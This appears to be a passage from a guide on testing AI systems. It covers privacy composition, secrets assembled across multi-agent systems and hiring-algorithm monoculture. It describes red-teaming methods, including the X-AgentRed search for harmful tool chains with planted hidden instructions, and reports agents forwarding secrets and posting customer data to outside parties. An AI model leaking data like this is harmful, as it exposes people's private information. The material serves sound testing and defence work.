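Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to each answer. The noise has to be large enough that any answer would be almost as likely if the system left out one person's record. A number, ε (epsilon), defines "almost". If D and D′ are two databases that differ in one record, and M is the procedure that produces the noisy answer, then M is ε-differentially private if

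Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

for every set S of possible answers. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so Maria's record can make no answer more than about 10.5% likelier. For a count of people, noise with a standard deviation of about 14 achieves this, which hides the difference between 41 and 40.

The manager could still ask the same question 100 times and average the answers. If the system draws fresh noise each time, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 1.4. Each answer reveals a little more, but the total privacy loss is predictable. Under the basic composition rule, k answers with a loss of ε each have a total loss of at most kε, so 100 answers at ε = 0.1 have a total loss of at most 10. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, lists this predictable composition as one of the method's two useful properties.

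The basic rule assumes the worst case, in which every answer shifts the evidence about Maria in the same direction by the full amount. Usually some of the shifts cancel out. The advanced composition bound takes advantage of this by allowing a small extra probability δ′, here one in a million, on top of the usual limit. The total is then at most

ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ′)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1).

For ε = 0.1, k = 100 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.05, for a total of about 6.3. The advanced bound helps only when there are many answers. At this ε and δ′, the basic rule gives the lower figure for up to 34 answers.

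Either total is too high to protect Maria much. A total of 1 would let the answers change someone's estimate of the odds that her record is in the database by a factor of at most 2.7, while a total of 6.3 allows a factor of about 550 and a total of 10 allows 22,000. Each answer passes easily on its own, but after a hundred answers the guarantee is weak.

The company can prevent this by setting a ceiling and refusing further questions once the answers have reached it. With a ceiling of 1, the basic rule allows ten answers at 0.1. A tester can check the noise, ask an eleventh question and see whether the system refuses. The US standards institute NIST has published guidance on judging claims of differential privacy, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

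### Why few guarantees have a budget

The calculation works because there is a limit on how much each noisy answer can reveal, whatever else the manager knows. Most harmless steps have no such limit. A list that matches customer numbers to names reveals little, and so does a list that matches customer numbers to purchases, but anyone with both lists knows who bought what. Counting each list as revealing nothing on its own would wrongly give a total of zero.

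Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this. Two AI agents that can't reach a forbidden result separately may reach it together if the result needs something from each. Spera concedes that the mathematics is simple and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, credit McCullough with the earlier result that connecting two secure systems can create an insecure one.

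Such dependencies are common. Spera examined 900 public benchmark runs in which an AI agent used several tools, and 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. Most of those steps were presumably harmless. A provisional patent covers Spera's method, so there is a commercial interest in the problem looking widespread.

The tester lists what the agents can access and writes rules such as "names plus purchases reveal who bought what". A program adds to the list every result whose requirements are all on it, then repeats until nothing new appears. The product fails if a forbidden result is on the final list. The program runs quickly even on long lists, but it can find only leaks that someone has written a rule for.

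*Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) comes closer to a budget for AI agents. It describes a shopping agent trained to behave the same way in two versions of a task that differ in the customer's private facts. An observer's advantage in telling the versions apart should grow no faster than the square root of the number of sessions. The measured advantage was 4.5 after one session and 9.4 after eight, within the limit of 12.7 (4.5 × √8). Without the training, it was 82.9 after one session. However, the 4.5 was measured on one set of test tasks, whereas ε in differential privacy holds for any question.

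### Fair parts and an unfair whole

One definition of fairness, individual fairness, requires a system to give people similar chances if they are similar in ways that matter for the task. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that systems which meet this definition separately can violate it when they compete for the same person. Certifying one component at a time, as companies would like to do, therefore doesn't guarantee that the combined system is fair by this definition.

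Their main example is a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement with probability 0.8. A furniture shop also bids. Ana has just moved house and is likelier to buy, so the shop bids for her with probability 0.5 and for Ben with probability 0.1. The shop pays more and wins whenever both bid. The chances of seeing the job advertisement are therefore

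- Ana: (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.40
- Ben: (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72

The employer treated Ana and Ben identically, and the shop had a legitimate reason not to. An audit of either advertiser would find nothing wrong, but Ben is almost twice as likely as Ana to hear about the job.

Dwork and Ilvento also offer a remedy. The website first picks one advertiser at random, and only that advertiser may bid. If the two advertisers are equally likely to be picked, Ana and Ben each see the job advertisement with probability 0.4. However, the website shows fewer advertisements, which its owner may not accept. Ben's chance of seeing any advertisement, for example, falls from 0.82 to 0.45.

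The result of a fairness test can also depend on how fairness is defined. Suppose everyone in one group has a 75% chance of admission to any college they apply to, while half of another group has a 100% chance and the other half 50%. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies to two such colleges, 93.75% of the first group get at least one place, but only 87.5% of the second do. The admissions system would then fail a test of equal group averages, even though the gaps between individuals have narrowed or stayed the same. Dwork and Ilvento regard this kind of failure as a technicality. Rejected applicants in the second group might disagree, so a fairness guarantee has to specify whether it applies to groups or individuals.

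### Secrets assembled from innocuous answers

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether language models can detect when harmless answers together reveal a secret. They split data tables among several AI agents. In one example, one agent's table matches customer numbers to names, another's lists the medical products each customer bought, and a third's contains insurance claims. A questioner who combines the agents' answers can infer that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for heart problems, which no agent could infer from its own table.

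The experiment covered 119 scenarios, which included both sensitive and legitimate combinations. A sensitive request counted as blocked only if the questioner, a language model, failed to infer the secret, and a legitimate request counted as successful only if the questioner got the right answer. The questioner received a correct plan for whom to ask and what to ask for, so the experiment measures how well the agents resist someone who already knows where to look.

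In the undefended version, the agents were told only to reason step by step. Other versions gave them the forbidden combination and the history of earlier questions. Some of these agents also estimated what the questioner was trying to learn, some voted several times on each request, and some shared their histories and voted as a group. In both kinds of vote, one vote to block was enough. Each cell below gives the share of sensitive requests blocked, then the share of legitimate requests that succeeded.

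| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Forbidden combination and history | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| Estimate of the questioner's aim | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Repeated votes by one agent | 97% / 57% | 93% / 61% | 81% / 66% |
| Votes by the whole group | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

Giving GPT-5 the forbidden combination and the history of past questions was enough to raise blocking from 71% to 92% without reducing success on legitimate requests. The same information didn't help Qwen3-32B, so a record of past questions is useful only if the model can reason about it. Estimating the questioner's aim made Qwen3-32B and Gemini much safer but lowered their success on legitimate requests by 12 or 13 percentage points, a drop that group votes avoided.

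A stricter measure pairs each sensitive request with a legitimate one and counts a success only when the agents handle both correctly. Gemini with group votes scored highest, at 62%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The data were synthetic, and Qwen3-32B acted as both questioner and judge. More importantly, every defended version was given the forbidden combination. A company would first have to identify it, for example by asking stakeholders which losses they refuse to accept.

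In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) looked for secrets that could be pieced together from messages in more ordinary teamwork, and found none. They ran 485 scenarios in business, finance, healthcare and law, and checked 179,098 messages and combinations of messages that didn't disclose a protected fact directly. A model judge flagged 550 of them as revealing the fact anyway, but a manual audit rejected every flag.

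The agents did leak secrets, but by forwarding them to colleagues who weren't authorised to have them. When Ogundoyin and Ikram added agents to a team, the secret reached one of the newcomers in up to 52% of scenarios. The two studies are compatible because Patil and colleagues built scenarios in which the pieces determined the secret, then sent someone to collect them. A tester should therefore start with plain forwarding, which is easier to detect, and also test for secrets assembled from pieces where the product's data can be joined in this way.

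### Limits on each agent in a chain

When agents pass work along a chain, a company might try to control leaks by limiting what each agent reveals. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) analyse a chain in which every agent has its own secret. They measure leakage by mutual information, the average amount that one thing reveals about another. They prove that if each agent's output reveals at most ε about that agent's secret, the final output of N agents reveals at most (2^N − 1) × ε about all the secrets, which is 31ε for five agents. They conclude that limits on individual agents aren't enough.

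The theorem doesn't establish this, because a high ceiling on leakage doesn't show that leakage ever gets near it. The same assumptions even lead to a lower ceiling. Let G_N be the amount that the output of N agents reveals about all their secrets. The last agent reveals at most ε about its own secret. It knows about the earlier secrets only through the previous agent's output, so it can't reveal more than G_(N−1) about them. This gives

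G_N ≤ ε + G_(N−1), and therefore G_N ≤ N × ε,

or 5ε for five agents. The leaks simply add up, as they do under the basic rule for differential privacy.

However, this holds only if the secrets are independent of one another and of everything else the agents receive. Otherwise, limits on each agent can fail completely. Suppose the first agent's secret is whether Maria is on sick leave. The agent looks at a coin toss and passes on the true answer if the coin shows heads, or the opposite if it shows tails. The message is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so alone it reveals nothing about Maria. The second agent's secret is how the coin landed. It uses this to recover the true answer and reports it. The report reveals nothing about the coin, so neither agent has revealed anything about its own secret, but anyone who reads the report knows whether Maria is on leave.

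Much the same happens in a real system if one agent replaces names with codes and another has the list of codes. A tester should therefore check what the agents share before relying on limits set for each agent separately.

In experiments by Asif and Mohammadi Amiri using LLaMA-7B on medical questions, an adversary failed to infer 42% of the secrets when the chain had two agents and only 21% when it had five. Penalising leakage during training raised these figures to 81% and 70%, but lowered the share of ordinary questions answered correctly by six percentage points. Without the penalty, the average leakage per agent also roughly doubled as the chain grew, so the experiment shows that longer chains leaked more, but not that fixed limits on each agent would have failed.

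### Searching for combinations nobody has listed

In all these tests, someone already knew which secret or outcome to look for. An AI agent with access to email, payments and hundreds of other tools can combine them in ways that no one has considered. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, automated the search for harmful combinations. Their procedure, published in October 2026, has six steps:

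1. **Describe the tools.** A language model lists what each tool needs before it can run, what it changes and what harm it could contribute to. A file-sharing tool, for example, needs a document, a recipient and permission to share. It gives the recipient access, which could expose confidential material.
2. **Connect them.** The model draws an arrow from one tool to another if the first tool's effect can meet one of the second's preconditions. Creating a document makes it possible to share one, but reading a document doesn't give the agent permission to share it.
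3. **Walk backwards.** The search starts from a tool that could produce a chosen harm, picks at random a tool with an arrow leading to it, and repeats this up to a set length. In reverse, the result is a candidate path to the harm.
4. **Write a scenario.** The model invents a benign request and a starting situation in which the path could cause the harm. There must also be a safe way to complete the request.
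5. **Run it.** The agent under test receives the request without being told about the harm. Two other models examine the record of what it did, and both must agree that real harm occurred, that its cause was plausible and that every request was benign.
6. **Learn from the result.** If the path caused harm, the search swaps in other tools to see whether the same weakness appears elsewhere. If the agent got stuck, the search identifies the missing precondition, corrects the arrows and rebuilds the earlier steps.

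In one scenario, a user asks the agent to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The agent looks up payments, refunds, orders and support tickets, all of which it needs for the task. It then posts a summary containing the customer's details in a channel that the company shares with an outside debt-collection firm. The lookups and the decision to send a summary are reasonable, but the summary includes too much information for a channel that the outside firm can read.

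Jung and colleagues, most of them at Meta, simulated 30 services with 914 tools, which their model connected with 29,367 arrows. They tested each of four AI models on 250 scenarios and compared the procedure with STAC, which combines harmless tool calls into harmful chains, and TRACE, which divides a harmful task into smaller ones. The table gives the percentage of scenarios that led to confirmed harm.

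| Model tested | TRACE | STAC | X-AgentRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.0% | 12.4% | 31.6% |
| Average | 2.7% | 10.5% | 19.2% |

X-AgentRed found the most harm in every model, though each result comes from a single run. Its lead over STAC could easily be chance for Claude Opus 4.8 (19 scenarios against 15), but that is much less likely for GLM-5.2 (79 against 31). Using feedback also helped, as variations on paths that had already caused harm did so again 27.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for random paths. Repaired versions of paths that had failed led to harm 15.5% of the time, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that a path is safe.

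These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users would come to harm. Every scenario included a factor chosen to make harm possible. Some factors were adversarial, such as hidden instructions in something the agent reads, while others were ordinary, such as poor planning or a service outage. The simulated user also adapted follow-up requests to the agent's replies until harm occurred or the turns ran out. The judges found evidence of harm from the opening request in only 1.1% of scenarios.

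The figures depend heavily on the judges too. Counting harm whenever either judge found it would raise the average from 19% to 43%. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the models tested, but it also wrote the scenarios and simulated the tools' responses. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a judge and a test subject. The models also worked under different conditions, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro can accept only 256 tools at a time. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the procedure finds weaknesses than of which model is safest.

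The graph also can't represent a harm that needs two results at once, because each arrow connects a single effect to a single precondition. Spera points out this limitation in graphs of this kind. The model that writes the scenario may supply the missing result, but the search doesn't look for it. A tester who knows of a forbidden combination should run Spera's check as well.

### Setting up the test

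A tester has to decide how long the paths should be. In X-AgentRed, the paths that caused harm typically had eight or nine planned steps, but longer ones weren't consistently more harmful, perhaps because each extra step gives the agent another chance to detect a problem. Ogundoyin and Ikram followed conversations for 20 turns. About two-thirds of the first disclosures in messages, logs and other outputs came by the third turn, but 22% came after the tenth. A three-turn test would therefore be quick but would miss about a third of these disclosures. It is sensible to base test lengths on real sessions and run some tests at the longest length the product allows.

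No choice of path length makes the search complete. Each tool in the X-AgentRed graph has about 32 outgoing arrows on average, so there could be roughly a trillion nine-step paths from one starting tool. A shortcut is also unlikely, because Franco and Gershenson proved that no general method can predict whether an agent will run a dangerous program. Prediction becomes possible if the agent has limited memory and running time, but nobody knows a method that stays practical as the agent grows. A test that finds no harm therefore covers only the kinds of paths the tester tried.

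The definition of harm should come from the guarantee. Two models may disagree about whether a billing summary is harmful, but "no customer's payment details reach anyone outside the company" is much easier to check. A program can compare the contents of each message with the customer's record and look up who belongs to the channel. Model judges are useful for paraphrases and hints that a program would miss, if a person checks what they flag. Without such checks, the count in Ogundoyin and Ikram's study would have included 550 false alarms.

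Someone also has to keep track of what the product has already disclosed. If each agent remembers only its own conversation, a user can get one piece from each. If the company tracks disclosures by user account, two colleagues can pool their answers. Tracking them by secret prevents that, but one employee's harmless question may then lead to a refusal for another employee the next day. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control, which attaches labels to data that persist as agents copy and combine it, and uses a policy to restrict where labelled data may go. It was the only mechanism in their survey that covered both secrets assembled from pieces and leaks that build up across sessions. A tester can check any of these controls by splitting the same sensitive combination across two agents, then two sessions, then two accounts, and recording which splits get through.

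A product could pass all of this by refusing almost everything, so the test also needs to include legitimate combinations. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared two filters. One removed every protected fact it detected, and the other first checked whether the recipient was allowed to have the fact. Secrets got through in about 28% of cases with the first filter and 29% with the second, but the first preserved only 20.5% of the permitted disclosures, while the second preserved 94.1%. Neither filter could guarantee that secrets never leak, mostly because both relied on the same detector, which missed many of them.

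The company should set both thresholds before the test. It might allow no leaks in 300 sensitive cases, which would put the leak rate for such cases below about 1%, and accept a fall of at most five percentage points in the share of legitimate requests completed. If about 65% of legitimate requests succeed, as in the experiments by Patil and colleagues, the tester needs roughly 700 of them with the defence and 700 without it to measure the fall to within five points.

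## Measuring patterns across many decisions

Decisions about people can add up to harm without anyone deliberately combining them. Suppose three employers each reject 40% of applicants. If they decide independently, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of people who apply to all three will be rejected by all of them. If they all use the same model in the same way, 40% will. Each employer still rejects 40% of its own applicants and can give the same good reasons for each decision, so an employer that checks only its own records won't notice any difference.

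Researchers call this situation an algorithmic monoculture. The term originally meant many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened it to include similar algorithms, such as models trained on the same data. A monoculture can arise among employers, lenders, colleges or competitors that share pricing software. The paper also named the harm that may result, outcome homogenisation, in which the same people or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. In hiring, this is systemic rejection, where every employer an applicant applies to rejects them.

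### Observed and expected rejections

To measure outcome homogenisation, a tester compares how many people every decision-maker rejects with how many they would all reject if their decisions were independent. With k decision-makers who reject shares f₁, f₂, …, f_k of applicants, the ratio is

H = (share of people whom all k reject) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k).

A value of 1 means systemic rejection is as common as it would be if decisions were independent. In the example with a shared model, H = 0.40 / 0.064 = 6.25.

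Dividing by the expected share prevents strict employers from looking like a monoculture just because they reject many people. But it also makes H hard to interpret on its own. If the three employers each rejected 90% of applicants independently, all three would reject 72.9% of people, so even a fully shared model could only raise H to 0.9 / 0.729 = 1.23. A tester should report the observed and expected shares along with H.

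Counting vendors cannot replace this measurement. In the 2022 experiments, models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Models adapted from the same foundation model (a large general model that developers adjust for particular tasks) did so only with some methods of adaptation.

### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 4,197,168 applications, which about 3.4 million people submitted from December 2018 to December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

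Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation and anything lower as a rejection. The employer makes the final decision, which the researchers couldn't see. But positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, so hiring managers were unlikely to consider applicants the model hadn't recommended. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications.

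Employers who use pymetrics get partly overlapping evaluations. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session can count against someone at several companies. Forty-two of the models also scored applicants for more than one company, and an applicant gets the same score wherever the same model is used. However, few applicants were scored by the same model at two companies, so the study mostly measures how much different models agree on the same gameplay.

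Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% got none. That 4% is only about 21 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 6%.

A naive baseline for ten applications, 0.418¹⁰ or about 0.016%, greatly exaggerates the effect because it ignores that some positions are much more selective than others. The observed rate is nearly 250 times that baseline. But if half of applicants chose ten positions that each reject 60% of people, and the other half chose ten that each reject 23.6%, the average rejection rate would still be 41.8%. Even with every decision independent, 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of the first half would get ten rejections, and almost nobody in the second half would. The overall rate would be 0.3%, about 19 times the naive baseline.

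Bommasani and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating a separate baseline for each applicant. They multiply the rejection rates of the positions the person applied to, then average the results over all applicants. The observed rate of systemic rejection was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. The paper plots the baseline for ten applications but doesn't print its value, so a reader can't calculate H from the 4%. In a related simulation, the baseline for ten applications was below 0.1%.

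### Similar models or similar judgements

Even the better baseline ignores differences between applicants. Employers with nothing in common will often reject the same weak candidate. Suppose half of applicants have a 66% chance of rejection at any employer and the other half have a 17.6% chance. The average is again 41.8%. If four employers decide independently, all four will reject about 19% of the first half (0.66⁴) and 0.1% of the second, or 9.5% of applicants overall. That is close to the 10% in the pymetrics data, even though the employers in this example don't share a vendor.

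To check whether systemic rejection is common without a shared vendor, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of systemic rejection matched the independence baseline. Bommasani and colleagues suggest the excess in their own data may therefore be distinctive to centralised screening. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing, apart from the traits they were studying. Real applicants differ in ability, so the experiment can't show how 156 separate employers would have judged the people who applied through pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues also had no independent measure of those applicants' quality. In Smith's interview *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), Bana says the paper contains no causal evidence.

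A trained model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so pymetrics could score people for jobs they had never applied for, a test that would be impossible with human recruiters. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,000 applicants, and pymetrics ran them through 495 models, which produced usable results for 939. Each of those 939 got a recommendation from at least 52 models (11%), so whether they were rejected from every job they applied for depended on which jobs they chose.

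Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers also simulated a more realistic search that was still wider than each applicant's actual one. For each applicant, they listed the models that had assessed that person, then added every model that shared an applicant with any of those. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew random sets of models from each list. The share of people rejected by every model in their set first fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The exact number of applications is uncertain because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person. Also, a model's recommendation only advances an applicant to a human recruiter.

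A red team could run this simulation before release, without waiting for anyone to be turned down. The team would need the models and a realistic sample of applicants.

### How pooling hides a failure

The pymetrics records also show how much a result can depend on the level at which a tester aggregates decisions. US regulators use the four-fifths rule to identify hiring processes that may discriminate. Bommasani and colleagues count a process as failing if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant.

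Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics also pooled the data and found no problem, but US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately.

| Level of analysis | Result for Black applicants |
|---|---|
| All positions pooled | Ratio of 0.90, which passes |
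| Ratio averaged across positions | 0.84, which passes |
| Each position separately | 136 of 772 fail (17.6%) |
| Each position, corrected for multiple tests | 82 of 772 fail (10.6%) |

The 772 positions are those with enough applicants who reported their race. With 772 tests, some would look significant by chance, so the correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%, or about four of the 82.

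These 82 positions are not benign individually, since testing any one of them separately would have revealed the failure that pooling concealed. Systemic rejection is different because it can occur even when every position passes, just as a system can be unfair when each of its components is fair. A reviewer who saw only one applicant's score would miss both problems.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) uses a warehouse job and a finance job to explain how combining results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each job. The warehouse model recommends 80 Black and 60 White applicants, and the finance model recommends 40 Black and 60 White applicants. Each group gets 120 recommendations from 200 applications, so the combined ratio is a perfect 1, but the finance job's ratio is 40/60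 = 0.67, which fails badly. In the real data, only four positions failed for White applicants, so complete reversals like this were probably rare. More likely, the many positions that passed diluted the ones that failed.

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, about 26% of their total, to the 82 positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-recommended group, 11,513 more of those applications would have succeeded at this stage. The researchers think the true extent is larger, because about 62% of applicants didn't report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the study. Failing the rule can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to *Fortune*'s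 request for comment.

An official audit could easily make the same mistake. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, and the worked example in its rules appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers. An auditor who followed that example could have cleared pymetrics without seeing any of the 82 failures.

### Different models with the same mistakes

An employer might try to avoid a monoculture by choosing a different vendor from its competitors. That helps only if the vendors' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have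 produced 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Some of this agreement may have arisen because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models from the same company agreed more than the questions alone would explain, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The models in the study are now old, but this last result suggests that better models' errors won't necessarily be more independent.

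Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate résumés for real job descriptions. In their simulated market, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had chosen at random, only 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, so even with a variety of models, applying to 20 employers gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances. However, the employers in each simulated market all advertised the same job, and some résumés may have deserved rejection everywhere.

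Correlated errors can mislead a red team too. If one model judges another's answers and both make the same mistake, the judge will mark a wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A team that uses a model as a judge should therefore check a sample of the model's verdicts against answers known to be right.

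### Sameness in writing and ideas

Harmful patterns can also arise without rejections. For example, a writing assistant might promise university applicants an essay that will stand out. Each essay may be excellent, but if the assistant gives thousands of applicants similar ideas, many of their essays will not stand out.

*LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* tested for this with 372,793 personal statements from four US universities, written before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The researchers measured the variety of words, the variety of ideas from sentence to sentence within an essay, and how distinct an essay's themes were from those of other essays. After the release, the words became more varied, but the ideas became less varied and the themes less distinct. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, so the researchers also ran a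 controlled experiment, which reproduced the pattern. A tester who measured only vocabulary would have concluded that the essays had become more diverse. Readers could make the same mistake, because the richer vocabulary made the essays seem more creative.

To measure the diversity of ideas across essays, a tester can use software that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The tester then averages the distance over all pairs of texts:

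D = average of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)],

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of two texts and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. If D is 0.50 for essays written without the assistant and 0.42 for essays written with it, diversity has fallen by 16%. A company that had promised a fall of no more than 10% would fail the test. Both sets of essays must answer the same questions, because a narrower choice of topics would also lower D.

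Product design and users' incentives can both affect the result. In a controlled experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), AI help improved people's essays, but a pair of assistants with different specialised roles preserved more diversity of ideas than a single general one. *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) found that writers with access to AI produced more varied work as a group when they were rewarded for originality than when they were rewarded for quality alone. A test on paid volunteers may therefore give the wrong answer if they have less reason than real users to be original.

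### Whether a monoculture shuts out more people

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that a monoculture excludes more people than a variety of algorithms would. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) first gives an example in which three candidates, A, B and C, compete for two jobs. If both employers rank them in that order, the first hires A, the second hires B, and C gets no job. If the second employer prefers C to B, B gets no job instead. One person is jobless in both cases because there are only two jobs. If every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out, whether or not the employers share a ranking.

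Whether monoculture is worse for a group depends on assumptions about the algorithms, according to Hedden and Raghavan, who find no set of assumptions obviously more realistic than the others. A single biased algorithm could exclude a whole group everywhere, while ninety different algorithms are unlikely to have the same bias. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that a candidate who comes second on all ninety lists can still end up without a job if each employer hires only its favourite and the favourites are all different people. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when everyone uses one algorithm.

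This argument is persuasive about jobs, as long as their number is fixed and each person takes only one, but it is weaker for screening. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if employers hired everyone above a fixed score, a monoculture would leave more people out. They set that case aside because the number of jobs would then depend on the algorithms, but a screening stage can work this way. In the pymetrics study, everyone who scored above 0.5 got a recommendation, so the number of people who reached a human recruiter somewhere depended on how closely the models agreed.

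Hedden and Raghavan answer that getting past a screen usually does little for someone who doesn't then get the job. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote both monoculture studies by Bommasani and colleagues, argues that only applicants who reach a human have had a chance at the job. In her view, people whom every screen rejects could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She proposes that individual employers add some randomness to their screening.

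The simulations by Kim and colleagues partly support each side. When 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, successful applicants got employers they liked better if all the employers used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. But the best-qualified applicants were less likely to get a job than when employers used different models. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when employers' preferences were random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. That is fairer to people who can't submit many applications, but worse for anyone the shared model underrates.

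Hedden and Raghavan are more concerned about the loss of information than about exclusion. Separate algorithms can correct one another's errors, and they are more likely to give an overlooked candidate a chance to prove their worth. In simulations, a varied set of algorithms outperformed a single shared algorithm of similar quality. A shared algorithm that pooled all the separate estimates did better still, though building one may not be practical.

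For a tester, much of this disagreement depends on what the product promises. "Each employer evaluates you separately" is false if two employers receive the same stored score, even if unemployment doesn't change. "Our screening does not keep qualified people out of work" is a claim about jobs, so a count of missing recommendations isn't enough to test it. A vendor could also promise that systemic rejection among people with four applications will stay below 1.5 times the independence baseline. That promise can clearly pass or fail, but someone has to justify the choice of 1.5, because there is no established standard for how much correlation is too much, whereas the four-fifths rule comes with a threshold.

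### The data an evaluator needs

No single employer can measure systemic rejection, because its records don't include what happened to its applicants elsewhere, but the vendor can. An outside evaluator needs the vendor's records of every decision, including rejections, with the date, employer, position, model and score. The evaluator also needs an anonymous code that identifies the same person across employers, and self-reported race or other group data for the tests of each position. Simulating applications that people never made also requires the vendor to rerun its models for the evaluator.

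The agreement with pymetrics, a useful precedent, gave the company 30 days to review a paper before publication and remove confidential information, but no power to veto the findings. Few vendors are likely to volunteer for such scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will make others even less willing. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

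Even a large dataset can contain few records useful for measuring systemic rejection, because people who apply only once provide no evidence of it. In the pymetrics data, 84% of applicants applied only once. Only about one in 94 applied to exactly four positions, and one in 6,500 to exactly ten. To have a 90% chance of distinguishing a systemic rejection rate of 10% from a baseline of 3%, an evaluator needs about 105 people with four applications each. At the pymetrics rate, that means collecting records on about 10,000 applicants. Distinguishing 4% from 3% would take about 3,400 such people, or records on more than 300,000 applicants.

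Testing a single position also requires many applicants. Bommasani and colleagues included positions with as few as 30 applicants who had reported their race, in line with official guidance. But if a model recommends 60% of one group and 45% of another, a ratio of 0.75, an evaluator needs about 170 people from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A position with 30 applicants will usually pass whether or not its model is fair, so the evaluator should report it as untested.

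Even complete records of decisions don't show whether the people who were turned down could have done the job. Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. This requires some extra interviews, but it provides the measure of quality that the pymetrics study lacked. If people whom every model would have rejected do as well as the rest, the employers can't defend their rejections as a shared judgement of merit.

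## Testing how people change with use

Many guarantees about AI systems depend on a person who can check the system, override it or do the work without it. An employer who doubts a screening model can ask a recruiter to read the applications. A bank promises that a loan officer can reverse any automated refusal, and a hospital promises that its doctors can carry on when the software goes down. These guarantees can fail even when every output is correct, because people who use the system can lose the skills they need to step in.

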